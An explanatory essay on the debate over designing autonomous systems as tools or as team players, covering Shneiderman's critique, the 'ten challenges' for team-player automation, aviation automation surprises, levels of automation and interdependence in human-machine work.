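# The case for treating autonomous systems as team players

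## What is the dispute about tools and teammates?

The field of human-autonomy teaming studies people and autonomous systems working interdependently toward a common goal. Many of its founders come from robotics and human factors, the study of how people work with technology. Since the early 2000s, they have argued that engineers should build automation to be a "team player", meaning a machine that does what coordination with people requires. The best-known critic is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2021) that designers serve people better by building powerful tools and presenting them as tools.

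Suppose a robot has to enter a damaged building, cross some rubble and close a valve while its operator sits outside with a camera feed and a slow connection. Engineers who design the robot as a tool put most of their effort into giving the operator a clear picture, responsive controls and a log of every command. Much of the robot may be automated, including its balance and grip, but the operator decides where it goes and when it acts. Engineers who design it as a member of a team let it choose some of its own actions, which gives them more to build. The robot should display its planned path before it takes a step. It should mark any foothold its sensors read poorly, so that an operator who sees on camera that the slab is loose can move that foothold and leave the others alone. It should warn the operator when its arm nears the limit of its strength, before the grip fails. Ideally, it would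 also detect whether the operator has noticed the warning.

A good tool could do several of these things, and a fair amount of the dispute is about whether the two designs differ in more than name. Some people who build such robots think they do. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) wanted robots to perform more like teammates and less like remote-controlled tools or automatons that work alone. They tried their design method in a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up to encourage the development of disaster-response robots.

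### Automation, autonomy and team

Automation means having a machine carry out a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is harder to define. In *Tools or Teammates?*, an online exchange among human factors researchers, McCarthy (2023) used supervision to distinguish the two. He defined automation as technology that people supervise and control, and an autonomous system as one that makes decisions or takes actions within some domain and can respond to problems that are new to it.

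A single machine can fall on both sides of that line, though. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter in a National Academies report for the US Air Force, addresses this by asking from whom a system is autonomous, and to do what. A spacecraft that puts itself into a safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for protecting itself, and perhaps none for choosing where to fly. A person who may take an action only on a direct order has low autonomy for that action, however capable they are. Autonomy in this sense is a system's ability to choose and carry out actions without moment-to-moment human direction, and it is always relative to a task and a setting. The rescue robot might be autonomous in keeping its balance but not in deciding which room to search.

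The National Academies committee starts from a definition of "team" by the psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues. A team is two or more individuals with assigned roles, a common goal and interdependence. Interdependence is the main test. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the committee does not count these as team members, because they have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding with the soldier. The same test excludes some groups of people, such as soldiers who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back. The dispute is partly about whether "individuals" can include machines.

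### Shneiderman's case for tools

The disagreement goes back at least to 1997, when Shneiderman publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that take the initiative based on information about their user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and control. He now expects successful technologies to be "supertools" and "active appliances" rather than teammates or partners. A supertool is a highly capable system that its makers present as an instrument under its user's control. An active appliance carries out a set job, as a dishwasher does. He also uses "tele-bots" for machines that people operate remotely.

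People who hear that a machine is their teammate will expect it to act like a colleague, noticing when they are in trouble and telling them when a task is beyond its abilities. Shneiderman doubts that designers can meet these expectations, and a user who holds them may discover the machine's limits at a bad moment. Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington raises a related objection in *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM. He says that calling AI a partner treats it as if it were human, even though only its answers matter and users don't have to consider its feelings as they would a human partner's.

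The dispute is also about who is responsible for a mistake. If the rescue robot brings a wall down on a survivor, somebody chose to send it in, somebody else wrote its software, and a company sold it. Describing the robot as a colleague that made a bad decision draws attention away from all of them. Shneiderman holds that people are responsible for what their automation does and must therefore be able to anticipate it. This is why he likes interfaces in which the user drags a file to the trash can and sees it drop in, and why he proposes fitting every robot with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses.

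One objection that probably deserves more attention than it gets is that designers who set out to build a teammate are likely to build something that resembles a person and fail to imagine alternatives. To help an older person clear up after dinner, they would make a robot that carries the plates to an ordinary dishwasher. Shneiderman would instead put a small dishwasher in, under or beside the dinner table, so the person can slide the plates in. He sees the same pattern in education, where tutoring programs with chatty humanlike avatars gave way to online courses that let learners see the gaps in their knowledge and set their own pace.

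Shneiderman's position is compatible with capable machines. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, describes the chart at the centre of Shneiderman's framework, which has human control on one axis and automation on the other. Shneiderman aims for high levels of both, though designers had long assumed that more of one means less of the other. A digital camera, for example, reads the light and steadies the image by itself, and the photographer still gets the picture they want.

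Some of his evidence would support his opponents' case just as well. He blames designs that put autonomy first for stock market flash crashes, deaths in self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The advocates of team players had also studied aviation. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) point out that flight management computers often leave airline pilots wondering what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. By their account, the problem is that the automation coordinates badly with its crew, and taking away its autonomy is only one possible remedy. The two camps also agree that a human should be in charge. The National Academies committee found that this was generally accepted within the teaming literature itself.

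### Who the defenders are

The defenders come from several overlapping research traditions. David Woods of Ohio State University and Gary Klein of the firm Klein Associates work in cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and their machines as one system that perceives, decides and acts. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich, Robert Hoffman and, later, Matthew Johnson belonged to the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, a laboratory that builds robots and software agents.

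A theory about conversation tied these two groups together. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, took the idea of joint activity from Herbert Clark, a scholar of language use, and generalised it to teams at work. In a joint activity, the parties coordinate an extended set of actions, and what each does depends on what the others do. A pianist may play the same notes alone or in a duet, but the duet takes extra work because the players have to keep together. The defenders think that most work with advanced machines is more like the duet, and that engineers keep building machines to work alone.

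Nancy Cooke came to machines through her work on team cognition, which is how teams take in information and make decisions as units. ASU News' *AI as teammate* (2024) lists her as senior scientific advisor to Arizona State University's centre for human, AI and robot teaming. Mica Endsley studies situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what will probably happen next. It bears on the dispute because an operator who has lost track of an automated system is poorly placed to take over from it. Endsley chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), and Cooke was a member.

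The early defence of team players already contained much of the objection to machines as teammates. Klein, Woods and colleagues put "team player" in quotation marks in their title. They judged that no automation then in use or on the horizon could fully enter into what they call the Basic Compact, the usually tacit agreement to work together, keep coordination going and signal when one can no longer take part. At most, they thought a machine might one day join a team the way a young child or a novice can, taking language too literally and missing nuance. The National Academies committee lists Klein, Feltovich and Woods among those who have made points similar to Shneiderman's.

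### The argument from 1960 to 2026

Tong traces the split to the early 1960s. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who became one of the architects of modern computing, hoped that people would think with a computer as they do with a colleague whose skills supplement their own. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart described computers as artifacts that extend a person's abilities. Tong calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, which seems too strong, because Licklider kept humans in charge. They set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while the computer does the routine preparatory work.

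The modern case for team players starts with Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*. They asked designers to build in two properties from the beginning: observability, which lets users see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and directability, which lets users redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in. Klein, Woods and their co-authors expanded this into ten challenges in 2004. The Florida group then applied the theory to engineering. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues made interdependence the central principle of robot design, and they published their full method in 2014. By 2019 the argument had reached AI researchers, when Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argued in *AI Magazine* that intelligent systems lacked "teaming intelligence", the knowledge, skills and strategies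 for managing interdependence.

The two sides confronted each other directly in 2021. Shneiderman published his essay that winter. In May, twenty-four years after their first debates, he and Maes appeared on the same conference panel. Wang, Maes and colleagues (2021) set the panel's question in *Designing AI to Work WITH or FOR People?*, which was whether the supertool or the collaborator is the better metaphor. In its report, released in draft that year and in final form in 2022, the National Academies committee defended the teaming metaphor against Shneiderman by name.

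The question is still open. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on it, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study in *Human Factors*, examines how the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool" affect people's acceptance of AI. It starts from the premise that adoption of the word "teammate" has outpaced the evidence.

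### Three claims

The case for team players is really three claims, and plenty of people accept one of them while rejecting another.

1. A machine can meet the definition of a team member.
2. Designing a machine for teamwork gives a better system than designing it as a tool.
3. As machines become more autonomous, designers have to support teamwork, whatever they call it.

Whether a machine can be a team member depends partly on how the term is defined. Cooke, replying to McCarthy in the 2023 exchange, used the definition from the team literature, in which members have different roles and responsibilities, depend on each other and work toward a common goal. This definition doesn't require members to be alike. She suggested thinking of machine teammates as members of another species, and search-and-rescue dogs are the usual comparison. Christopher Miller, who accepts her conclusion, raised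 the case of a lever in the same exchange. A lever is a machine, separate from the person who uses it, and the two have different roles in a common job, yet he does not tend to think of it as a teammate. He concluded that complexity and independence of action must also matter, and that the difference between a tool and a teammate is one of degree. Even an agreed definition might not settle the dispute, because Shneiderman could grant that some robot satisfies it and still advise the robot's makers never to call it a teammate when talking to customers.

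Experiments can test the claim about better systems, but only if the two designs differ in what the machine does. Comparing identical robots labelled "teammate" and "tool" tests only the label. An experiment could instead compare a robot that displays its plans with one that hides them, but a defender of supertools would want the displays too. Michael Rayo, a colleague of Woods at Ohio State, would drop both words as guides to design. In the McCarthy exchange he noted that some researchers allow machines to be team players but not teammates, and he warned that "tool" is also a dangerous label. A machine that processes data and presents a conclusion changes how the person working with it thinks, and a designer who pictures a simple tool such as a hammer may overlook that.

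The claim about rising autonomy is the most ambitious. Johnson and Vera argue that the more intelligent a technology is, the more it needs collaborative skills. They present this as a paradox, since one would expect a machine that can do a whole job alone to need less from the people around it. Their most everyday example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The original model bumped around the room at random. The later 980 model builds a map and plans a route, and along with that ability its makers added cleaning maps on the owner's phone, a notice when the job is finished and a way to schedule the next one. Johnson and Vera count these as teaming features. Shneiderman would also ask for a map and a schedule on a phone in an active appliance, so he could accept much of this claim without calling the vacuum cleaner a teammate.

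## What must a machine do to be a team player?

Both sides can agree that a robot vacuum cleaner should come with a map, but the defenders of team players also have a theory, developed in response to failures, about which features a machine needs. When an automated system and its operators fail together, investigators have traditionally blamed the operators. Christoffersen and Woods thought this was nearly backwards. In their view, many such systems work only because people are resourceful enough to make up for machines that give them little information and cooperate badly. Their two requirements, observability and directability, would give people the information and cooperation they lack.

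Designers have to provide both, and Woods and Sarter (1998) had already explained why in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. A user who can see that a machine is solving a problem badly, but can't influence the solution, can only take over by hand. Designers often propose this, but it means that either the machine does the whole job without using what the person knows, or the person has to take on the whole job, without help, while the situation is getting worse. Woods and Sarter wanted users to be able to correct one part of a solution and leave the machine working on the rest, as the rescue robot's operator does by moving a single foothold.

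A designer of supertools could accept all of this. The theory of joint activity goes further because its requirements are mutual. A pilot has to be able to anticipate the autopilot, and the autopilot, unlike a simple tool such as a hammer, also has to anticipate the pilot.

### What people do when they coordinate

Herbert Clark studied how much coordination an ordinary conversation takes. The speakers must follow each other, prepare their replies, judge when to speak and repair misunderstandings, usually with no script and nobody in charge. Klein and colleagues worried about basing a theory of teams on this one analogy, because a conversation involves little advance planning and no precise synchronisation. They therefore added relay races, road traffic and high school football coaching. Most of their evidence is examples like these, which illustrate the theory but don't really test it.

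On their account, an activity is joint only if the people in it intend to work together and depend on one another. Two researchers who each write half a paper and paste the halves together don't qualify, because neither one's work affects the other's. People in a joint activity have to meet four requirements: a Basic Compact, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground.

A convoy of two cars shows what the Basic Compact involves. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, but he could follow Alice, who does and is going in the same direction. Alice has to know he is following her, because she will need to drive more slowly, stop weaving through traffic and give up a shortcut that is hard to follow. Suppose a friend arranges the convoy and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off, so that she has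 to circle back and look for him. A direct agreement would commit both of them to signal before leaving the convoy.

The parties to a Compact needn't share a larger goal. Drivers on a highway are strangers who each want to arrive safely, and that is enough for them to follow the same rules. A driver who is rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break those rules, and can switch on the emergency blinkers to warn everyone else.

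Traffic also depends on mutual predictability. A driver who glances away from the road relies on the car in front not to stop without warning. Teams that have worked together for years can predict one another from experience. Bureaucracies with high staff turnover can't, so they use written procedures.

Mutual directability means that each party can redirect the others as conditions change, and responds when the others try to redirect it. An airline dispatcher used it when he noticed a line of thunderstorms ahead of a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami and rerouted the plane with the captain's agreement. Controllers in a later sector put the plane back on its original route. The captain agreed because he assumed they knew about the storms, but they didn't have complete weather data. The dispatcher, who was handling about thirty other planes, never learned of the change. The plane was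 trapped south of the storms and circled until fuel ran low, and then the crew flew through the weather to land.

Everybody in that case was easy to redirect, but they lacked common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. Common ground lets a relay runner say only "stick" when handing over the baton. Klein and colleagues think that it erodes constantly and that no amount of documentation can prevent this. They kept finding the same pattern, in which one person wrongly believes that a colleague knows something. The colleague doesn't know that he is supposed to know it, so he never asks, and the first person takes his silence as confirmation.

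They explain the mistake with a ladder that Clark devised for conversation, in which the receiver of a message has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Inferring earlier steps from a later one is fairly safe, since someone who acts on a message has probably read it, but inferring later steps from an earlier one is risky, since a message that has arrived may still be unread. During an Army exercise that the authors observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed, so he radioed him to point it out. The display gave everyone the same picture, as intended, but gave the commander no evidence that anybody had looked at it.

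### Agreeing to work together

The ten-challenges paper turned these requirements into demands on "intelligent agents", meaning software and robots that plan and act with some independence. The number ten has no deep significance, since several of the challenges overlap, and four of the paper's five authors cover much the same material as six requirements in their chapter on common ground.

The first item on the list is the Basic Compact, which requires an agent to accept the joint goals and its own role, help maintain common ground, and signal when it is unable or unwilling to continue. This is meant to prevent a machine from dropping out while the others carry on, unaware. Programmers had already made some progress with all-software teams by giving the agents a shared formal model of the team's goals and commitments. Under this model, an agent that fails must notify the others.

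People expect much more from a partner. Klein and colleagues use the example of driving directions from a website. In 2004 such sites could find the fastest route, the shortest one or one that avoided highways. A traveller might prefer the least confusing route, but that depends on which parts of town she knows and which landmarks she would recognise. A program without this common ground can't represent her goal, so it can hardly commit to it.

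The second challenge is for an agent to have adequate models of the other participants. It needs some idea of whether the pilot is having trouble, and whether the crew is following a standard procedure or has adapted the plan after a disruption. Otherwise, it may withhold help from a person who needs it or offer it to one who doesn't. For example, when pilots program their route into the flight management system, they may make a choice without foreseeing its effects further along. A good colleague would notice this and mention it. To do the same, the computer would have to work out the consequences, which it is well placed to do. It would also have to work out which of them this particular pilot doesn't expect, but no instrument on the aircraft measures a pilot's expectations.

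### Predicting and redirecting the machine

The third challenge is mutual predictability. An agent should not act capriciously or out of sight, and it should be able to predict what its human partners will do. The aim is to avoid "automation surprises", in which an aircraft does something its crew didn't expect or fails to do something they did expect.

In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) had pilots fly full simulated missions on the Airbus A-320, then one of the most automated airliners. In a scenario that Klein and colleagues take from this work, a pilot has programmed an approach to runway 24 Left, with altitude limits for several points on the way down. Air traffic control then moves the flight to runway 24 Right. When the pilot enters the new runway, the system accepts it but also deletes the altitude limits, which still apply. The only sign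 of the deletion is that two indications disappear from the display. A human copilot would have kept the limits without discussion. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 noticed but couldn't recover before the aircraft broke a limit, and 2 recovered in time.

This scenario doesn't show how often such events happen on real flights. Woods and Sarter report that coordination breakdowns occur occasionally in service and usually have no serious consequences because pilots are good at catching them, but that these breakdowns contributed significantly to a small number of near misses and accidents. According to an earlier National Academies report, researchers had also noted similar effects in medicine, ground transport, process control and shipping.

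Pilots use their mental model of a machine to predict what it will do, and these models vary in quality. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events involving aircraft automation. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86% across events. A gap that wide suggests that some parts of the automation are much harder to understand than others, and it is hard to explain by pilots' carelessness.

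"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" suggests that more intelligent machines may surprise people more. People readily hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings are easy to see, but they hesitate to trust complex agents in the same way. Adaptation adds to the difficulty. A cockpit program might learn a pilot's habits and rearrange its prompts to suit them while the pilot is still learning where the prompts appear. Each change undoes some of what the pilot has learned, and a pilot who expects more changes has less reason to adapt at all. So a machine that gets better at predicting its user may become harder for that user to predict, although the theory requires each to be able to predict the other.

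The A-320 study gives weak support for the same conclusion. Sarter and Woods found that surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft, and that crews seemed to have more opportunities to step in late or not at all. They suggested that greater autonomy and tighter links between the aircraft's systems might explain this. Shneiderman could reasonably cite the finding as a reason to keep machines simple.

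The fourth challenge, directability, partly answers this worry. Bradshaw and others were working on "policies", explicit rules that limit what an agent may do in a given context. An operator might, for example, forbid a robot to enter occupied rooms. A separate mechanism enforces the policy, so a faulty or malicious agent can't exempt itself, and people can change the rule without rewriting the agent's code. The agent can still adapt within limits that people can rely on.

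Policies solve only part of the problem. A rule against entering occupied rooms makes the robot safer to work with, but it doesn't help an operator who wants the robot to search the remaining rooms in a different order. Woods and Sarter point out that users sometimes want to specify every decision in part of a problem, and sometimes only want to nudge the overall solution. Designers have to study the actual work repeatedly to learn which kinds of correction will make sense to users. Some researchers had also proposed software that adjusts the policies automatically as circumstances change. Klein and colleagues saw that this would bring back the original trade-off, because people would then have to predict the software that sets the limits.

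### Showing and reading intentions

Pilots who described incidents to Woods and Sarter asked how they had got into a particular mode, a configuration of the system that can change the effect of an input. Challenge five is to prevent this kind of confusion by making an agent's targets, state, capacities, intentions and upcoming actions obvious to the people who work with it.

The cockpit already displayed much of this information, but crews generally discovered a misunderstanding only when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish observability from the availability of data. The main flight display did show the current mode, but one pilot told them that changes can sneak in "unless you stare at it". They propose judging a display by whether it helps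 people notice things they weren't looking for, which is a demanding test. The moving map does fairly well, because a glance at it shows where the aircraft is heading. Designers have found it much harder to build an equivalent for climbs and descents, which has to combine three dimensions of space with time.

This challenge goes against the common design advice that good automation should be barely noticeable. The authors reply that people need to think of the machine as an agent taking part in the activity. A pilot can often guess a colleague's reasoning by asking what she would think in his place. This doesn't work with a flight computer, so the computer has to display things that a colleague could leave unsaid. The defenders seem to differ here from Shneiderman, who wants a clear display but would rather users think of the machine as an instrument. Woods and Sarter quote a joke that somewhat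 supports his view, defining a software agent as a program whose interface is so obscure that its user has to think of it as a quirky but powerful person. If that is right, people may start to treat a machine as a person because its makers failed to explain it.

The sixth challenge is that an agent should also be able to observe and interpret the signals that people give, including pauses and changes of pace. The pilots in the Woods and Sarter study complained that the automation interrupted them when they were busy. Klein and colleagues cite accidents in which pilots left out critical steps after air traffic controllers interrupted a checklist to ask them for information.

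People have ways of avoiding badly timed interruptions. At NASA's mission control in Houston, a flight controller who needs to speak to a colleague on another subsystem first listens to that colleague's voice channel. If the colleague is dealing with something urgent, a less important question can wait. Most machines in 2004 had no comparable access to what their operators were doing. Researchers were trying to infer people's mental state from physiological measurements, but Woods and Charles Billings, a specialist in cockpit automation, doubted this approach. Even an accurate stress reading wouldn't show what the person was worried about or whether the machine's message would help.

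### Changing the plan

Teams sometimes have to revise their goals as well as their actions, so challenge seven is to build agents that can negotiate goals. These agents must convey their current and possible goals, and change them when the team's situation changes. The system in the runway case could not do this. The pilot wanted to land on a different runway and still respect the altitude limits, but the system treated the new entry as a replacement for the old one and offered no chance to object.

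A simple confirmation message would have prevented that error, and any competent tool could provide one. Harder cases involve several parties whose goals conflict. On the flight to Miami, the dispatcher wanted to keep the plane away from storms, while the second controller was dealing with traffic along the coast. To settle such a conflict, an agent has to ask what each instruction was for and look for a plan that serves both purposes. An agent that can't represent or reason about its own goals can only carry out whichever instruction came last.

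In 2004, most planning software took in a set of goals and produced what was meant to be a complete plan. Challenge eight is to develop planning and autonomy technologies that support collaboration instead, on the assumption that any plan is tentative and that people and machines will keep renegotiating it. The aim is to avoid a plan that suits the original situation but leaves everyone stuck when the situation changes.

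The authors' main example is the "collaboration management agent" of James Allen and George Ferguson, a program that coordinates teams of people and robots. It keeps an overall picture of the plan from whatever reports are available, looks for failures that are becoming more likely, and evaluates changes that other agents propose. When a task exceeds one agent's abilities, it can recruit another. It also adapts its messages to the recipient, since a person may want a diagram that would be useless to a robot.

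Replanning mid-job is difficult because team members will have completed different amounts of the old plan. If a rescue team changes its route through a building, one robot may already be on the wrong floor, and someone has to decide whether to bring it back. The authors conclude that designers must build every element of an autonomous system for this give-and-take, because a coordinating program alone isn't enough. That is a large demand, and they don't estimate its cost.

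### Managing attention and its costs

The ninth challenge is attention management. Team members direct one another to the signals that matter and try not to bury them in irrelevant ones. In the main flight-deck example, ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, so one wing produces less lift than the other. The automation compensates, so the aircraft keeps flying normally and the crew may not know anything is wrong. As the ice gets worse, the automation has to compensate more, until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew may then take over too late, or be unprepared for an aircraft that suddenly handles badly. Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy transfer of control" and say the general problem played a part in several incidents and accidents.

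In a well-coordinated human crew, they suggest, the pilot at the controls would mention the unusual effort, or a colleague would notice it. This may overestimate human crews. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator session in which a fuel leak made one wing lighter than the other. The captain suspected a faulty gauge, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling poorly, but he was keeping it level and assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. Much like the automation in the icing example, the first officer had compensated for a problem without telling the others, although he could explain himself afterwards.

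The crew needs to know when the automation is having difficulty or taking extreme action, and what counts as extreme depends on the circumstances. It is hard to choose a threshold for an alarm, because a low one sets it off so often that people learn to ignore it, and a high one makes the warning too late to be useful. Designers have also tried a sound that plays whenever the automation is active, but operators usually remove it because it is a nuisance. Woods and Sarter recommend feedback that increases in stages. Sarter and her colleagues had some success with vibrations, which people can feel without looking away from their work. The vibrations let them keep track of changes in the automation and attend only to unusual ones.

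Each of these measures takes somebody's time, so the final challenge is to limit the time and effort spent on coordination. A relay team could run a 400-metre race with 24 fresh runners instead of four, but the extra handovers would lose more time than the fresher runners gained. Machines often add to the work of coordination without anyone planning it. A physician checking how an anaesthetic is affecting a patient may have to watch a monitor for thirty seconds after the reaction first becomes measurable, and may have to trick the system into showing the important figures.

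The effort of coordinating also tends to increase when people can least spare it. The more trouble there is, the more they have to monitor, decide and communicate, and the more a clumsy interface burdens them. The paper proposes that agents conform to people's needs rather than requiring people to adapt. It mentions Eric Horvitz's work on software that weighs the expected benefit of interrupting a user against the disruption. Still, the tenth challenge conflicts with several of the others, because showing intentions, negotiating goals and confirming that a message has got through all take effort. A team that skips these steps to save time risks a breakdown. The paper offers no general rule for how much coordination is enough, and there may not be one.

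### How far the authors thought machines could go

The authors expected even future agents to be childlike team members at best, so they hoped researchers could devise restricted types of Compact for particular settings. Until then, people would have to supply whatever the machine's side of the agreement lacked.

William Clancey, another researcher on people and software agents, argued that their joint work should not be called teamwork. In his view, true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets a participant have a personal project, beyond a job or a task, and existing agents were better described as assistants. Klein and colleagues largely accepted his account of the machines, but kept the vocabulary of teamwork because they thought it would help engineers build automation that causes fewer surprises. Their claim is therefore weaker than the one critics sometimes attribute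 to them. They also compared slavishly imitating human teams to insisting that aeroplanes must flap their wings because birds do.

Billings and Woods saw a lasting asymmetry between people and machines in their ability to coordinate, and expected it to make human-agent teams difficult to design under any approach. Billings thought of automation as one class of the many resources available to a human operator, which sounds close to Shneiderman's view. He also defined human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with its operators, and evidently saw no contradiction between the two ideas.

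In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) called the asymmetry "Norbert's Contrast", after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He wrote that artificial agents are literal-minded and disconnected from the world, while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. He thought effort and investment could move either side away from its starting point, but expected both to drift back once the effort stopped.

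The pilot and the flight computer differ in both skill and motive, and the difference in skill might disappear sooner. Better software could interpret instructions less literally, respond correctly to a pause, or keep an altitude limit that still applies. It is harder to see what would give a flight computer a stake in the landing, whereas the pilot is on board and will have to answer for what happens. A Basic Compact between people is partly a commitment to accept inconvenience for others, as Alice does when she slows down for Bob. Engineers can program a car to slow down for the one behind it, and Bob would get home just as well, but Clancey would still say that the car was only assisting him.

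## Why is dividing up the tasks not enough?

Designers of automation have usually broken a job into tasks and given each task to a person or a machine. This practice, called function allocation, starts from a simpler idea than the theory of joint activity. The best-known guide to it dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, working on air traffic control, compared what people and machines do best. People were better at improvising and using judgement, for example, and machines at speed, repetition and calculation. Engineers came to call this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

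In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT faced a harder case. They were studying underwater robots that people operated remotely, and nobody could yet build a robot to do such work alone. They proposed supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to machines and then monitors them. They also described a range of designs between manual control and full autonomy, which later researchers condensed into ten levels of automation:

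1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
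9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied levels of automation to four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and acting on it. A radar system could then be highly automated for sorting data but have a low level of automation for choosing which aircraft to turn.

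The middle levels of automation appealed to researchers partly for safety. Earlier designers had tended to assign each task entirely to the person or the machine, and an operator with nothing to do easily loses track of events. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored a range of levels in a control task because the middle ones might keep the operator involved.

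### The substitution myth

Function allocation works best when tasks are separate, so that whoever does one needn't know much about how the others are going. The team-player researchers think demanding work is rarely like this. Johnson and colleagues quote the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who noticed that when one takes the assignment of tasks literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated". The plan for dividing the tasks omits these problems, but people still have to solve them on the job.

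Giving a task to a machine also changes the tasks that remain. The "substitution myth" is Christoffersen and Woods's term for the belief that a machine can take over a human activity without changing the rest of the system. In the A-320 runway case, for example, the flight computer took over rebuilding the approach, but the pilot then had to check what the computer had deleted, a new task that no designer had assigned to anyone.

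The National Academies committee describes several effects of this kind. One is an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983. As automation becomes more advanced, the human contribution becomes more crucial, but operators are less likely to have kept the manual skills they need when they take over. Another is that people hand over a task partly to do something else, so their attention is often elsewhere when the machine fails. In both cases, an allocation chart would show the operator with one fewer task, and a designer might conclude that the job had become easier.

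Some researchers responded by letting the allocation change during the work. An adaptive system might take over a task when its operator is overloaded and hand it back later. Bradshaw, Johnson and their colleagues spent years on systems like this before turning to interdependence. They found that the main difficulty was identifying what to adjust and when, and that it was hard to predict how any one change would affect the rest of the system.

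### What a level leaves out

Suppose two rescue robots both work at level 5, so each proposes a foothold and steps on it if the operator approves. The first shows only the foothold and an "approve" button, while the second also shows how reliable its sensor reading is, which footholds it rejected, and where it plans to go next. The tasks are divided the same way in both cases, but the first robot's operator has little basis for a decision and will probably approve everything.

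In their 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues broke down a version of level 6 to show that the scale mixes two kinds of work. In their version, the person asks for options and the computer finds them. The person then asks for a selection, the computer makes one, and the person approves it. The computer starts, and afterwards the person can ask for a report. Finding options is work on the task itself, whereas approving and reporting are needed only because two parties are involved.

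They then listed what each party needs from the other. To approve an action sensibly, the person needs the reasoning behind it and some idea of how confident the computer is. The computer needs the person's preferences before it selects an action, and any constraints before it starts. To give a useful report, it needs to know what to tell whom, when and how. The number 6 doesn't specify any of these needs. In the level's description, the computer also informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the original chart has no stop function, perhaps because it presents as a sequence what the two parties do at the same time.

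The list of needs makes it easier to see what the person would lose from a proposed change. Suppose the designers let the computer go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for a request. This might raise its level of automation, but the person would no longer see the options and would have one less chance to steer. A designer who had only the scale of automation levels would have to build both versions and compare them to find this out.

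Even the order of the levels is questionable. A computer that filters the options, and is the person's only source of them, may have more influence over the outcome than the person who chooses, even though finding options seems a lesser job than choosing among them. A level, like autonomy, also depends on the task. Some cars in DARPA's Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles, could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous on a city course and fully autonomous on an empty road. Sheridan and Verplank had allowed for this by limiting their table, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied the levels to whole systems, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected.

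### Dependence and interdependence

Johnson and his co-authors wanted designers to start from the relationships between the parties, and in 2014 they published definitions for this purpose. Capacity is everything inherent to an entity, such as knowledge, skills, abilities and resources, that it needs to perform an activity competently by itself. An entity is dependent if it "lacks a required capacity to competently perform an activity in a given context", and independent if it has that capacity. A robot that fetches a can of soda has to know where the refrigerator is, open it, recognise the right can and have enough battery charge, so a robot with excellent software can still be dependent when its battery is low.

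Both terms describe one party at a time. Interdependence is Johnson and colleagues' term for "the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on" to manage the dependencies in a joint activity. Some of these dependencies are required ("hard") and others are opportunistic ("soft").

A blind person with a guide dog shows how one dependency can create another. The person can't see to get around safely, so they rely on the dog to guide them. But then somebody has to control where the dog goes. This second dependency exists only because of the first. Meeting it, say with a set of commands, may create further requirements, since the dog has to learn the commands and the person has to be able to tell whether it is obeying. An allocation chart for the pair would correctly assign avoiding obstacles to the dog and choosing the destination to the person, but it would omit what they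 need to coordinate, such as the harness.

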